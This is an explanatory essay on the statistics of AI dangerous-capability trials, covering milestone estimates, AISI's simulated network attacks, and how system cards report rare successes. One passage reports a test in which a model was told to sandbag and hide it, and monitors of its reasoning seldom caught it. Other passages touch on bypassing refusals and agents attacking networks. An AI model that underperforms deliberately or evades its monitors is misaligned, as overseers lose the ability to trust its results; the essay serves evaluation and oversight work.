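4. Subtract the mean without AI, $100. The effect of AI on these people's takings is between −$90 and $0.

The true effect in the example is zero, which is one end of the range. The range is wide because AI tripled the success rate, so the procedure discards two-thirds of the successes in the AI group. If both groups had the same success rate, it would discard nothing and the bounds would be equal. Lee bounds are therefore least informative when AI has a large effect on success, which is the result an uplift trial is designed to detect. Sampling error widens them further, since each bound in this example is based on two people.

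The assumption that AI harms nobody also matters more than it may seem. Without it, the two people who would succeed unaided might both fail with AI because of bad advice, and the six successes with AI might all be new. This is consistent with the data whenever the two success rates add up to less than 100%. Nobody would then succeed both with and without AI, so there would be no effect on takings to estimate for that group. The incorrect cloning advice in the Active Site transcripts makes some harm plausible.

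Souto and colleagues instead assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics, whether someone would succeed is unrelated to how large their success would be. Any remaining difference in size between the treated and control groups then reflects the treatment. In the example, the assumption fails unless the measured characteristics separate the $10 successes from the $100 ones. They acknowledge that unmeasured factors affecting both success and size would bias the result, and that their adjustment for imbalances among the successes does not remove this bias.

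In trials of AI agents, unlike most trials with people, testers can have two agents attempt the same contract from the same starting point. They can then see which contracts both agents exploit and compare the sizes of those exploits. This comparison is much closer to like with like, and it does not depend on the newer agent succeeding wherever the older one did. Each agent still needs several attempts per contract because results vary between runs.

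### Evidence from a cancer trial and simulations

Souto and colleagues applied their two-part model to 520 cancer patients who received chemotherapy with or without the drug panitumumab. The outcome was the number of days with severe side effects, which was zero for about a quarter of patients. The drug added about ten such days per patient on average. It raised the chance of having any by only about 3 percentage points (interval −4 to 10), so most of the increase came from additional days among patients who had at least one.

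The size part can still be affected by how long each group is observed. Patients on the drug stayed in treatment for an average of 130 days, compared with 84 for the others, so they had more time to accumulate side effects. Counting only the first 84 days reduced the raw difference in days with severe side effects from 12 to about 3. Similarly, an agent with a longer time limit may steal more per success without being any better at finding flaws. Thirteen patients with severe side effects were also wrongly scored zero because their records lacked complete dates. Ten of them were in the drug group, which makes the drug's effect on the success part (here, having any severe days) look smaller.

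Souto and colleagues compared their method with four others on 100 simulated data sets per setting. Their method fits both parts with large collections of decision trees and uses Duan's smearing. One of the others was an ordinary two-part model with a gamma regression for sizes, and another added 0.01 to every outcome and fitted a single gamma regression. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in the units of the outcome, for log-normal sizes with 500 observations, about 40% zeros and simple relationships between the variables.

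| Method | Error in individual effects | Error in the average effect | Bias in the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, decision trees | 1.53 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Two-part, gamma regression | 1.81 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Add 0.01, gamma regression | 2.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| One part, decision trees | 3.66 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Both two-part models did better than the single-part models on both kinds of error. The new method predicted individual effects better than the gamma version, but its estimate of the average effect was much more biased (0.41 versus 0.03). The paper reports that the new method had the lowest individual error in this setting, although a flexible Bayesian mixture scored 1.41. The mixture's intervals were about 13 times as wide, which made them nearly useless.

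Adding 0.01 distorted the results less here than adding a constant does when testers average log(y + c). Gamma regression models the logarithm of the mean, not the mean of the logarithms, so a shift of 0.01 barely changes what it estimates. The model's weakness is that it uses one smooth distribution to describe both the cluster of values at 0.01 and the successes.

When the relationships between variables were curved, both gamma models did much worse. The ordinary two-part version produced absurdly large estimates in 4 or 5 of every 100 data sets, and the add-a-constant version did so in 5 to 9. Even the typical individual error for log-normal sizes was about 4.0 for the ordinary version and 4.3 for the add-a-constant version, compared with 1.6 for the decision trees. Having two parts therefore doesn't prevent large errors if the regression inside each part has the wrong shape.

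When about 85% of outcomes were zero, the add-a-constant model broke down. In one setting, the ordinary two-part model also did worse than a single-part model, even though its assumptions were correct, because it had only about 75 nonzero outcomes for estimating 12 size coefficients. The new method's developers, who ran the simulations, reported that it remained stable.

They did not test anything above 85% zeros, and many elicitation trials have a much higher share. In the Active Site trial, 94% of participants failed the core tasks. A trial of 500 attempts with a 3% success rate would have about 15 successes. With so few successes, testers have little reason to use decision trees or models with a dozen coefficients. A success rate and a mean success size for each group, along with a list of the individual sizes, give nearly all the information in the data.

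## Can progress through intermediate steps stand in for rare full successes?

When every attempt fails, a trial has no successes whose size it can model, but some attempts may have got further than others. Testers record these differences with **milestones**, intermediate steps an agent must pass before full success. Some testers measure the success rate at each milestone separately and calculate the chance of passing them all. Others let the agent start from the beginning and report how many steps it completes on average.

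### Multiplying the steps

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the **milestone method** in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), for tasks that agents almost never complete. It has four steps.

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. Prepare a starting state for each milestone, in which all the earlier work is already done.
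3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and record how often it passes that milestone.
4. Multiply the results.

The estimated success rate of a full attempt is therefore

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i once the agent has passed all the earlier ones.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its true success rate is 1%. In 100 full attempts, only about ten reach the second milestone, and the estimated success rate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Running each milestone separately 100 times reduces the standard error to 0.43 points. This takes 200 milestone runs, compared with about 110 for the full attempts. Using the same number of milestone runs for full attempts would reduce the standard error only to 0.74 points.

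Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone estimate never has a larger variance than the direct estimate if each milestone gets as many runs as the full task would have had. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact formula.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

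DeepMind's "Implement paper" task had four milestones and belonged to a set on self-proliferation, which covers abilities such as setting up infrastructure and acquiring resources. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Using a uniform prior on the success rate at each milestone, Phuong and colleagues calculated from each model's forty failures that a full attempt would succeed less than once in 2,700 times (the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval).

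Forty failed full attempts would give a far weaker limit, an exact 97.5% upper bound of 8.8%.

| Evidence and method | Upper limit on the success rate of one full attempt |
|---|---|
| Forty failed full attempts, exact bound | 8.8% |
| Ten failures at each milestone, four separate exact bounds multiplied | 0.9% |
| Ten failures at each milestone, published credible limit | below 1 in 2,700 (0.04%) |
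| Ten failures at each milestone, one joint confidence bound | 1 in 16,600 (0.006%) |

The joint bound shows most clearly where the precision comes from. If the four success rates are p₁ to p₄, all forty runs fail with probability

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰.

Among all the rates that give this record of forty failures, ten at each milestone, at least a 2.5% chance, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when the four rates are equal. The condition is then (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, the same equation as for forty full attempts, so p is again 8.8%. Here p is the rate for a single milestone, and a full attempt has to pass all four, so the upper bound on full success is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Multiplying the four separate bounds of 30.8% is much too pessimistic, because forty failures would be almost impossible if all four rates were that high.

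The published limit also depends on how the testers divided the task. Before anyone has run the agent, a uniform prior on each of four milestones puts half the probability on a full success rate below 2.5%. Dividing the same task into eight milestones would lower that median to about 0.05%. A prior that looks neutral about each step therefore heavily favors a low success rate on the whole task.

### When one cause decides every step

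Multiplying the milestone success rates is valid only if the rate measured at each milestone still applies to an agent that has just passed the previous ones. Suppose an agent refuses to cooperate in 95% of runs and passes all four milestones in the other 5%. A fresh run from any prepared state then succeeds 5% of the time. Multiplying the four rates would give a success rate of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, although the true rate is 5%. Forty failures in a row would also be unsurprising for this agent, with a probability of about 13%.

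*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example. It also cites work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software reliability, in which testing components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system if the components' results may depend on each other in any way. For "Implement paper", the bound would return to 8.8% if we allowed for one cause that decides every step. The entire improvement from 8.8% to a small fraction of 1% therefore depends on an assumption about how the steps are related, and we can't test that assumption with forty failures. Prior knowledge of the agent can help. Multiplying is much easier to defend if logs show that the agent fails different milestones for unrelated technical reasons than if it refuses all of them.

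### Other routes to the goal

Højmark and colleagues checked the method against actual success rates on ten tasks, mostly short sequences of coding and calculation adapted from the GAIA benchmark. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 on each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. They took the starting states from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone instead of having a person write them.

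The estimates were good when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The actual rate was outside the 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. The agent had succeeded on that task once in 100 full attempts, so the miss could be chance.

When only the final answer counted, the actual rate was outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all seven. Agents had reached the right answer without passing all the expected milestones, but the method estimates only the chance of success through all of them. Two of the misses were smaller than two percentage points, which is within the noise for a rate measured on 100 runs, but others were large. On a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the estimate was 39% and the actual rate was 79%.

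For dangerous capabilities, underestimates are worse than overestimates. These tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the method. Real intrusions usually offer more choice. For example, an agent that can't crack a password may find an unpatched server instead. The agent's success rate was also below 10% on only one of the ten tasks. On that task, which involved modifying a simple program twice, the method estimated a success rate of 0.1%, and the agent succeeded in 3% of attempts. A thirtyfold underestimate is worrying in a method meant for rare successes, but it comes from a single task and three successes.

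### Scoring the help an expert gives

If an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. In **expert best-of-N**, the model writes N possible next actions at each point, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. Picking the action at position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by

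1/(i(i + 1)).

The first action on the list gives a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The idea is that an agent that needs little help is close to succeeding alone.

However, the factors don't correspond to real probabilities. If nearly all of the model's suggestions would work, the agent needs no help and the factor should be close to 1, but it can't exceed 1/2. Højmark and colleagues found that the resulting estimates were too low on every task and barely correlated with the actual rates.

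| Task | Milestones | Actual rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 2 | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The fault is clearest in the doubling task, where the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on, and almost never fails. If the expert accepts the first suggestion at each of eight steps, the estimate is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, as in the table. Adding a trivial step to any task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, halves its estimate without making the task noticeably harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert bits of help into success rates, because an easy task with many steps can need as many bits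 as a hard task with few.

These estimates were averages over only three runs per task, with 16 suggestions at each point. They excluded runs that failed even with help, which should have made the averages too high, so the true bias is probably worse. The score can still show where an agent needed help, and expert guidance can bring out rare behaviour that ordinary runs would miss. But the score shouldn't be used to claim that a success rate is low.

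### What a failure costs the attacker

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that an attacker's chance of succeeding after many tries depends on what the attacker loses at each failure, so even a correct success rate for one full attempt isn't enough to determine it. They count **step attempts**, single tries at single milestones, and compare two extremes. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the first milestone, while under full retention the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and retries the one it failed.

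They apply both rules to the forty failures on "Implement paper" to find how many step attempts an agent could make while its chance of finishing stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts under full reset and 10 under full retention.

The gap follows from the number of ways to succeed. Under full reset, the agent needs four consecutive successes. At the worst-case rate of about 8.8% per milestone, any particular run of four has a 1 in 16,600 chance, and in B step attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin. The chance of finishing is therefore at most

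(B − 3) × 0.088⁴,

which stays below 1% up to B = 169. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised this to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that takes account of the attempts wasted on failed runs.

Under full retention, the four successes can come anywhere among the attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 sets of four, of which only seven are consecutive. At 8.8% per milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven, and over 99.9% in 185. With the same record and the same number of attempts, success can therefore be unlikely or almost certain, depending on how much progress is retained. To support the 1% claim for 185 attempts with full retention, testers would need about 820 failures, divided evenly among the four milestones.

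The difference between full reset and full retention grows with the attacker's budget. For a four-milestone task with large budgets, multiplying the number of attempts by 16 doubles the number of failures that testers need under full reset, but multiplies it by 16 under full retention. For a million step attempts and a target of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that testers need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

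In most real tasks, a failure erases some progress but not all of it. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it when the next step goes wrong, unless the defenders notice and change it. Participants in the Active Site laboratory trial could retry a failed task without repeating everything before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model such cases with checkpoints that divide the task into segments, so that a failure erases progress only within the current segment.

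Checkpoints also affect which milestones are worth testing. Suppose a task has one segment of three milestones and another of one, and the agent passes each milestone 10% of the time. The short segment takes about ten attempts and the long one more than a thousand. With a budget of 100 attempts, the agent will almost certainly get through the short segment, so failures there are weak evidence about the risk. In the limit of rare risks and large budgets, the best design allocates nearly all runs to the long segment, divided equally among its three milestones.

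### Prepared states and real ones

All these results depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of reaching that milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. Neither their audit nor the forty failures test this assumption.

A prepared state could easily make the agent look worse than it is. An agent that has worked through the first three milestones has its own notes and knows where it put its files, whereas one that starts at the fourth has to understand somebody else's work. During a long campaign, an agent might also learn from its earlier failures. If the prepared state is tidier than anything the agent would produce, the measured rate is too high, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

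Where agents pass at least some milestones on their own, testers can check the assumption by saving the states the agents reached and comparing success rates from those states with success rates from the prepared ones. This was impossible for "Implement paper" beyond the first milestone, because neither model had passed any milestones. The conclusion that full success is extremely rare was therefore hardest to test where the agents were weakest. The published bound would hold if there were one fixed route, no shared cause, comparable starting states and a single full attempt, but none of these conditions was tested.

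### A network attack in 32 steps

Counting the steps completed in full attempts avoids prepared states, because every run starts from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines and no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

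AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over 10 attempts and never finished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a later GPT-5.5 result and results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

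| Model | Finished | Exact 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | – |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | – |

The completions alone are weak evidence that these models differ in capability. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview were equally capable, Mythos Preview would get all three successes about 11% of the time. Even the rise from 3 to 6 completions between its two versions could be luck (one-sided P-value of 18%). A real improvement is more believable because the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version could not finish it.

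Step counts are most informative before any model finishes. An institute that recorded only completions would have had nothing but zeros until April 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and could already measure how their progress changed with computing budget. That kind of warning helps people decide when to strengthen defences, even if it doesn't give the date of the first complete attack. Partial progress can also be harmful, since an intruder may steal data long before controlling the whole network.

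### What the average leaves out

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or roughly 220 in total, and its three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. Excluding only one model's best runs makes the comparison unfair, but it shows that 22 doesn't describe a typical run. Most of Mythos Preview's lead in steps comes from the same three successes that the completion count already includes, so the two outcomes are not separate evidence.

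Very different success rates can also produce the same average. The next table gives three ways to average 16 steps out of 32.

| Pattern | Share of attempts that finish |
|---|---|
| Every attempt stops after step 16 | 0% |
| The agent has the same 95.3% chance at every step and stops at its first failure | 22% |
| Half the attempts finish and half fail at step 1 | 50% |

Under the equal-chance pattern, an average of 22 steps implies a 46% success rate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview finished 0% and 30% of their attempts, less often than expected under this pattern. Ten attempts are too few to reject the pattern, since an agent with a 22% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. However, the pattern is unrealistic because the agents can retry a step until they run out of tokens.

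AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports ten runs per model from July 2026, gives better evidence that the steps differ in difficulty. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so ranking the models by tokens used to that point would have put it first. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, ending about as far along as the older Opus 4.5. A few hard steps seem to determine how far a model gets, and an average that gives reconnaissance and network takeover one point each can't show which steps those are.

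The step where a model stalls also doesn't reveal why it stalled. AISI notes that GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long operation organised. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure there was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Prepared states would be useful here for diagnosing the cause, rather than for multiplying success rates across steps. If GLM-5.2 passed step 12 easily when started just before it with a fresh budget, the problem would probably be sustaining a long operation, and a human partner who took over at that point might get it moving again.

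### Steps per token

Like success rates, step counts depend on the token budget. AISI stopped attempts at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. In AISI's paper on the ranges, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens.

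AISI's chart of progress against tokens covers a wide range, but the number of runs behind it changes. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. A bend in one of those lines at 10 million could just mean that the remaining runs were better or worse than the rest. The shaded bands span the worst run to the best, so they tend to be wider for models with more runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average would be narrower.

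Extending the trend until the average reaches 32 steps would not predict the first complete success. Mythos Preview's runs varied so much that it first finished when its average was 22. A model whose runs all stall at the same hard step might never finish, however many tokens it gets. AISI expects undefended ranges to become saturated as models improve, so it is developing new ones with active defences, where an attacker may lose the access it has already gained if a step fails.

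## What should a report of such a trial state?

Developers publish most of their dangerous-capability results in system cards and model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Many of these documents don't give the counts readers need to check a claim about a rare success.

Singh (2026) audits how eight developers reported tests that their models never or almost never passed, in an appendix to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Singh searched documents from January 2025 to August 2026 and took one claim per developer, preferring the earliest document that gave a zero or near-zero result with a count. The selected documents all date from 2025, and three give counts. The upper bounds in the last column come from the exact formula for all-zero records.

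| Developer and model | Result | What the count refers to | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Runs of a single task | 25.9% of runs of that task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, solved if any of 30 tries worked | 52.7% of similar challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, solved if any of 5 to 30 tries worked | 20.6% of similar challenges |

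Anthropic's trial made at least 120 attempts, 30 at each of four challenges, which is twelve times as many as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's looks like the smallest trial. Those attempts are good evidence about the four challenges but poor evidence about any others. Google varied the number of tries with the complexity of the challenge, so its 13 challenges could represent from 90 to 365 attempts, and readers can't work out a success rate per attempt.

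The claims that Singh selected from four other developers have no denominator. Amazon reported that its model stayed within its safety thresholds, xAI reported that Grok 4 performed below human professionals, and Meta reported that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini. Singh found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral, among 50 news posts.

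Singh acknowledges that the audit can't show how common these practices are, because it covers one claim per developer and the missing denominators may appear elsewhere. Kaur found a similar gap in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures. Only one result had an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none came with the clustering information needed to interpret it.

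### What "0%" can mean

If Microsoft's 0% means no defects in 20 responses, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 13.9%. If it means none in 2,000, the bound is 0.15%. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which bound is closer to the correct one.

A reported 0% may not mean that there were no defects, because 4 defects in 1,000 responses is also 0% when rounded to the nearest whole number. For a dangerous capability, the difference between none and four matters a great deal. Writing "0 of 1,000" or "4 of 1,000" removes the ambiguity and takes hardly more space.

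### Two system cards from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports some results very clearly and others very unclearly. The clearest comes from a test of whether models can exploit flaws in Firefox. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 categories of crash, and Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 trials, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 trials. The only important omission is how Opus 4.8's 22 exploits were spread over the 50 categories.

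A second test, ExploitBench, asks models to exploit 41 known bugs in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The column for complete exploits lists only "0" for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, so readers have to work out the denominator themselves. Anthropic ran five trials per bug and used two versions of the test, one of which prompted the model to keep going if it stopped early. If each version had five trials per bug, there were 410 attempts. The column must count attempts rather than bugs, because Opus 5 scored 99, and the maximum would be 82 if each bug counted once per version. The upper bound on Sonnet 5's success rate per attempt is then 0.7% if the attempts are independent, or 7% if all attempts at the same bug succeed or fail together.

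Anthropic also reports partial progress on this test, which makes the zero more informative. In the version with prompting, Sonnet 5 reached an average of 4.18 of the 16 graded stages.

On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyber operations, Sonnet 5 has a solve rate of 3.3%, averaged over nine challenges. Anthropic doesn't state the number of attempts per challenge. The rate could come from 3 successes in 90 attempts, with an upper bound of 8.4%, or 9 in 270, with a bound of 5.7%. It could also mean that the model solved one challenge 30% of the time and never solved the other eight. A defender would want to know whether the successes were concentrated in one challenge, since a 30% success rate on one kind of attack is a much more specific warning than a low rate on all of them.

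The same card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. On one simulated network, Opus 5 finished the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer one, Doing Life, it never finished but reached step 22 of 23, and the summary doesn't give the number of attempts. That number matters because 50 failed attempts are stronger evidence than five that the model can't finish, and because the best attempt tends to get further with more attempts.

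OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI told the model to underperform on purpose and hide it, then measured how often a monitor reading the model's reasoning noticed. On a software benchmark, the share caught "dropped to zero". OpenAI used 50 tasks with three samples each, but the share counts only samples in which the model did underperform, and there could be far fewer than 150 of those. If there were 15, the monitor's true detection rate could be as high as 18%. If there were 100, it could be at most 3%. A second monitor caught 2.1%, which could be one sample in 48 or three in 143.

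OpenAI did better in reporting the comparison with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model never underperformed on this benchmark, even when told to, so there were no cases for the monitor to detect. OpenAI left the result out of the chart and explained why. Plotting it as 0% would have implied that the monitor had missed every case.

Outside testers also report zeros in words, without counts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63%, 30% and 39% on easy, medium and hard challenges, and says that neither of the two models tested solved an "Elite" challenge. The Elite result matters most for judging the limits of the model's ability, but the sentence reporting it gives neither the number of Elite challenges nor the number of attempts.

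### What a reader needs

Readers need the estimand before any number, because most of the later choices, such as how to score a refusal, depend on it.

Readers then need the number of attempts, tasks and successes, and how the successes were spread over the tasks. Kaur's reading of the model card for Claude 2 shows the problem with counting prompts instead of responses. The card reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. In one flagged case about half the sampled responses were affected, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so nobody can calculate how often users would receive one.

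A report should give the number of refusals, crashes, time-outs and ordinary failures, and state how the testers scored each kind. OpenAI gives two scores for its biology tests, one that counts refusals as failures and one that counts them as successes. On a test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% by the first method and 90% by the second. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how 16 refusals were scored. Counting every refusal as a success almost certainly overstates the model's ability, but giving both scores lets readers see the full range.

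A report should state the method used to calculate the interval, the confidence level, whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, and any allowance for clustering. Some of OpenAI's charts are labelled "95% Wilson interval", which doesn't show whether the calculation treated three samples of the same question as independent. Kaur recommends giving the exact bound for the actual counts and, where clustering matters, a second bound from a model such as the beta-binomial. The report should also state the assumed correlation and its source. A sentence of explanation is sometimes as useful as the interval. In an evaluation published by NIST, the testers explain that the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber score is less certain than other models' scores because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

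Success rate and success size need separate figures, and if there are only a few successes, the report can simply list their sizes.

Elicitation is harder to summarise, but a report can at least state the budget. On UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a step count without a token limit is hard to interpret. Anthropic's description of ExploitBench is a good example. It gives the 300-turn limit and the 12-hour time-out, and states that the safeguards were off and that nobody built a custom scaffold to raise the scores. Testers should also describe the techniques that didn't help. AISI asks its researchers to record both negative and positive elicitation results, mainly to avoid repeated work, but the same record lets outsiders judge how hard the testers tried.

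Readers also need to know which decisions the testers made before seeing the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state whether a score could count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. For full credit, they must give the score ranges that would count and state whether they set those ranges before or after running the test. Without that last detail, a developer could look at a score and then declare it reassuring.

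Plans can also cover an excess of zeros. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, fixed in advance what would happen if a pilot showed damage rates near zero on every task. The researchers would first strengthen the distractions in the existing tasks, and only then write new ones. They also decided beforehand that a split between tasks that always fail and tasks that never do would count as a finding, not a design flaw. Testers who decide on such changes only after a disappointing pilot can easily keep adjusting until they get the result they expected.

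Last, a report should show how the answer changes under other defensible choices. Kaur's template for all-zero results has 22 fields and includes most of the items above. Kaur says laboratories already have all the data for it, which seems optimistic because one field is for how often the procedure would appear to succeed on a safe model, and Kaur admits elsewhere that this is hard to estimate. Readers can calculate many of the other fields themselves from a shorter report that gives the raw counts.

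### One trial, reported twice

Suppose testers let an agent attack 24 simulated banks five times each, and it succeeds three times in total. A full report could fit in one paragraph and a small table.

> The estimand is the chance that one attempt by the released model, with its refusals left in and a limit of 10 million tokens, takes money from a simulated bank of this kind. The model succeeded in 3 of 120 attempts (2.5%), twice at one bank and once at another. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.3% if attempts are independent. It is 9.9% under a beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, taken from a pilot. Before the trial, the testers chose this second bound as the main result and 10% as the highest acceptable value. The bound is just below that limit and would exceed it with a correlation of 0.6. The model took an average of $3,000 per success and $75 per attempt,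 or $7.50 per attempt without the largest theft. If all 12 refusals had been successes, the rate would be 12.5%, with an upper bound of about 19% even for independent attempts. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools on six practice banks. The 120 attempts cost $4,800, or $1,600 per success. After seeing the results, the testers noticed that both robbed banks ran the same outdated login software, which they had not planned to examine.

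| Outcome | Attempts | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 3 | Success: $200, $700 and $8,100 |
| Refusal | 12 | Failure |
| Token limit reached | 18 | Failure |
| Other failure | 87 | Failure |
| Total | 120 | |

Someone who wanted to reassure readers could summarise the same data as "The agent failed 97.5% of the time, took an average of only $75 per attempt, and had a success rate that was not significantly different from zero."

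All three statements are based on calculations. The last comes from the ordinary error bar, which runs from −0.3% to 5.3%, although three thefts prove that the rate is above zero. A single theft of $8,100 accounts for 90% of the money in the $75 average. Readers also aren't told that the model refused in a tenth of the attempts, and someone who stole a copy of the model might be able to remove those refusals.

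The data could equally support an alarming headline, such as "AI agent robs one bank in twelve", which is also true, but only because the agent had five tries at each bank.

### Could a full report help an attacker?

Some details in a full report could be dangerous. The transcript of a successful attack may contain a working exploit, and the prompts that overcame a model's refusals would work for other people too. Even a table of results by task could show criminals which kinds of attack the model does best. Publishing the tasks also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not, which spoils the test for later models.

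These are good reasons to withhold prompts, transcripts and some task descriptions, but much weaker reasons to withhold a denominator. Anthropic keeps the CyScenarioBench challenges private, yet its card lists the names of all nine and omits how many times each model tried them. The number of tries would have been far more informative about the result than the names, and practically useless to an attacker. Where results by task are sensitive, testers can remove the names and report only, for example, that one task had two successes, another had one and 22 had none.

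Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the private tasks were fair or the successes genuine. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold the test sets and control access to them. These bodies could also read the transcripts and confirm the published counts. In biology, though, even the finding that a model can complete a certain step may be worth hiding. The testers could then give the full result to a government institute and say publicly that they withheld it, so that nobody mistakes the omission for a zero.

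### Do decision-makers need a single number?

A minister or company board deciding whether a model can be released may have little use for a correlation of 0.5. A table of alternative analyses also lets each side pick the figure it prefers. A single headline number avoids this, provided the testers chose it before the trial and tied it to the decision.

The upper bound is usually a better headline figure than the observed rate, because a small trial with no successes then produces a high number instead of a falsely reassuring zero. In the invented trial, the headline figure would be 9.9%, just under the 10% limit. If the decision depends on what attackers can afford, the cost per success that Irregular proposes may be more useful. A cost of $1,600 per success would worry many banks more than a 2.5% success rate.

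However, no single number can serve every decision. The 9.9% bound applies to the released model, which refuses some requests. The bound relevant to protecting the model's files from theft could be about 19% or more, nearly twice the limit. A board that saw only the first number might correctly approve the release under its own rule, then spend too little on security.
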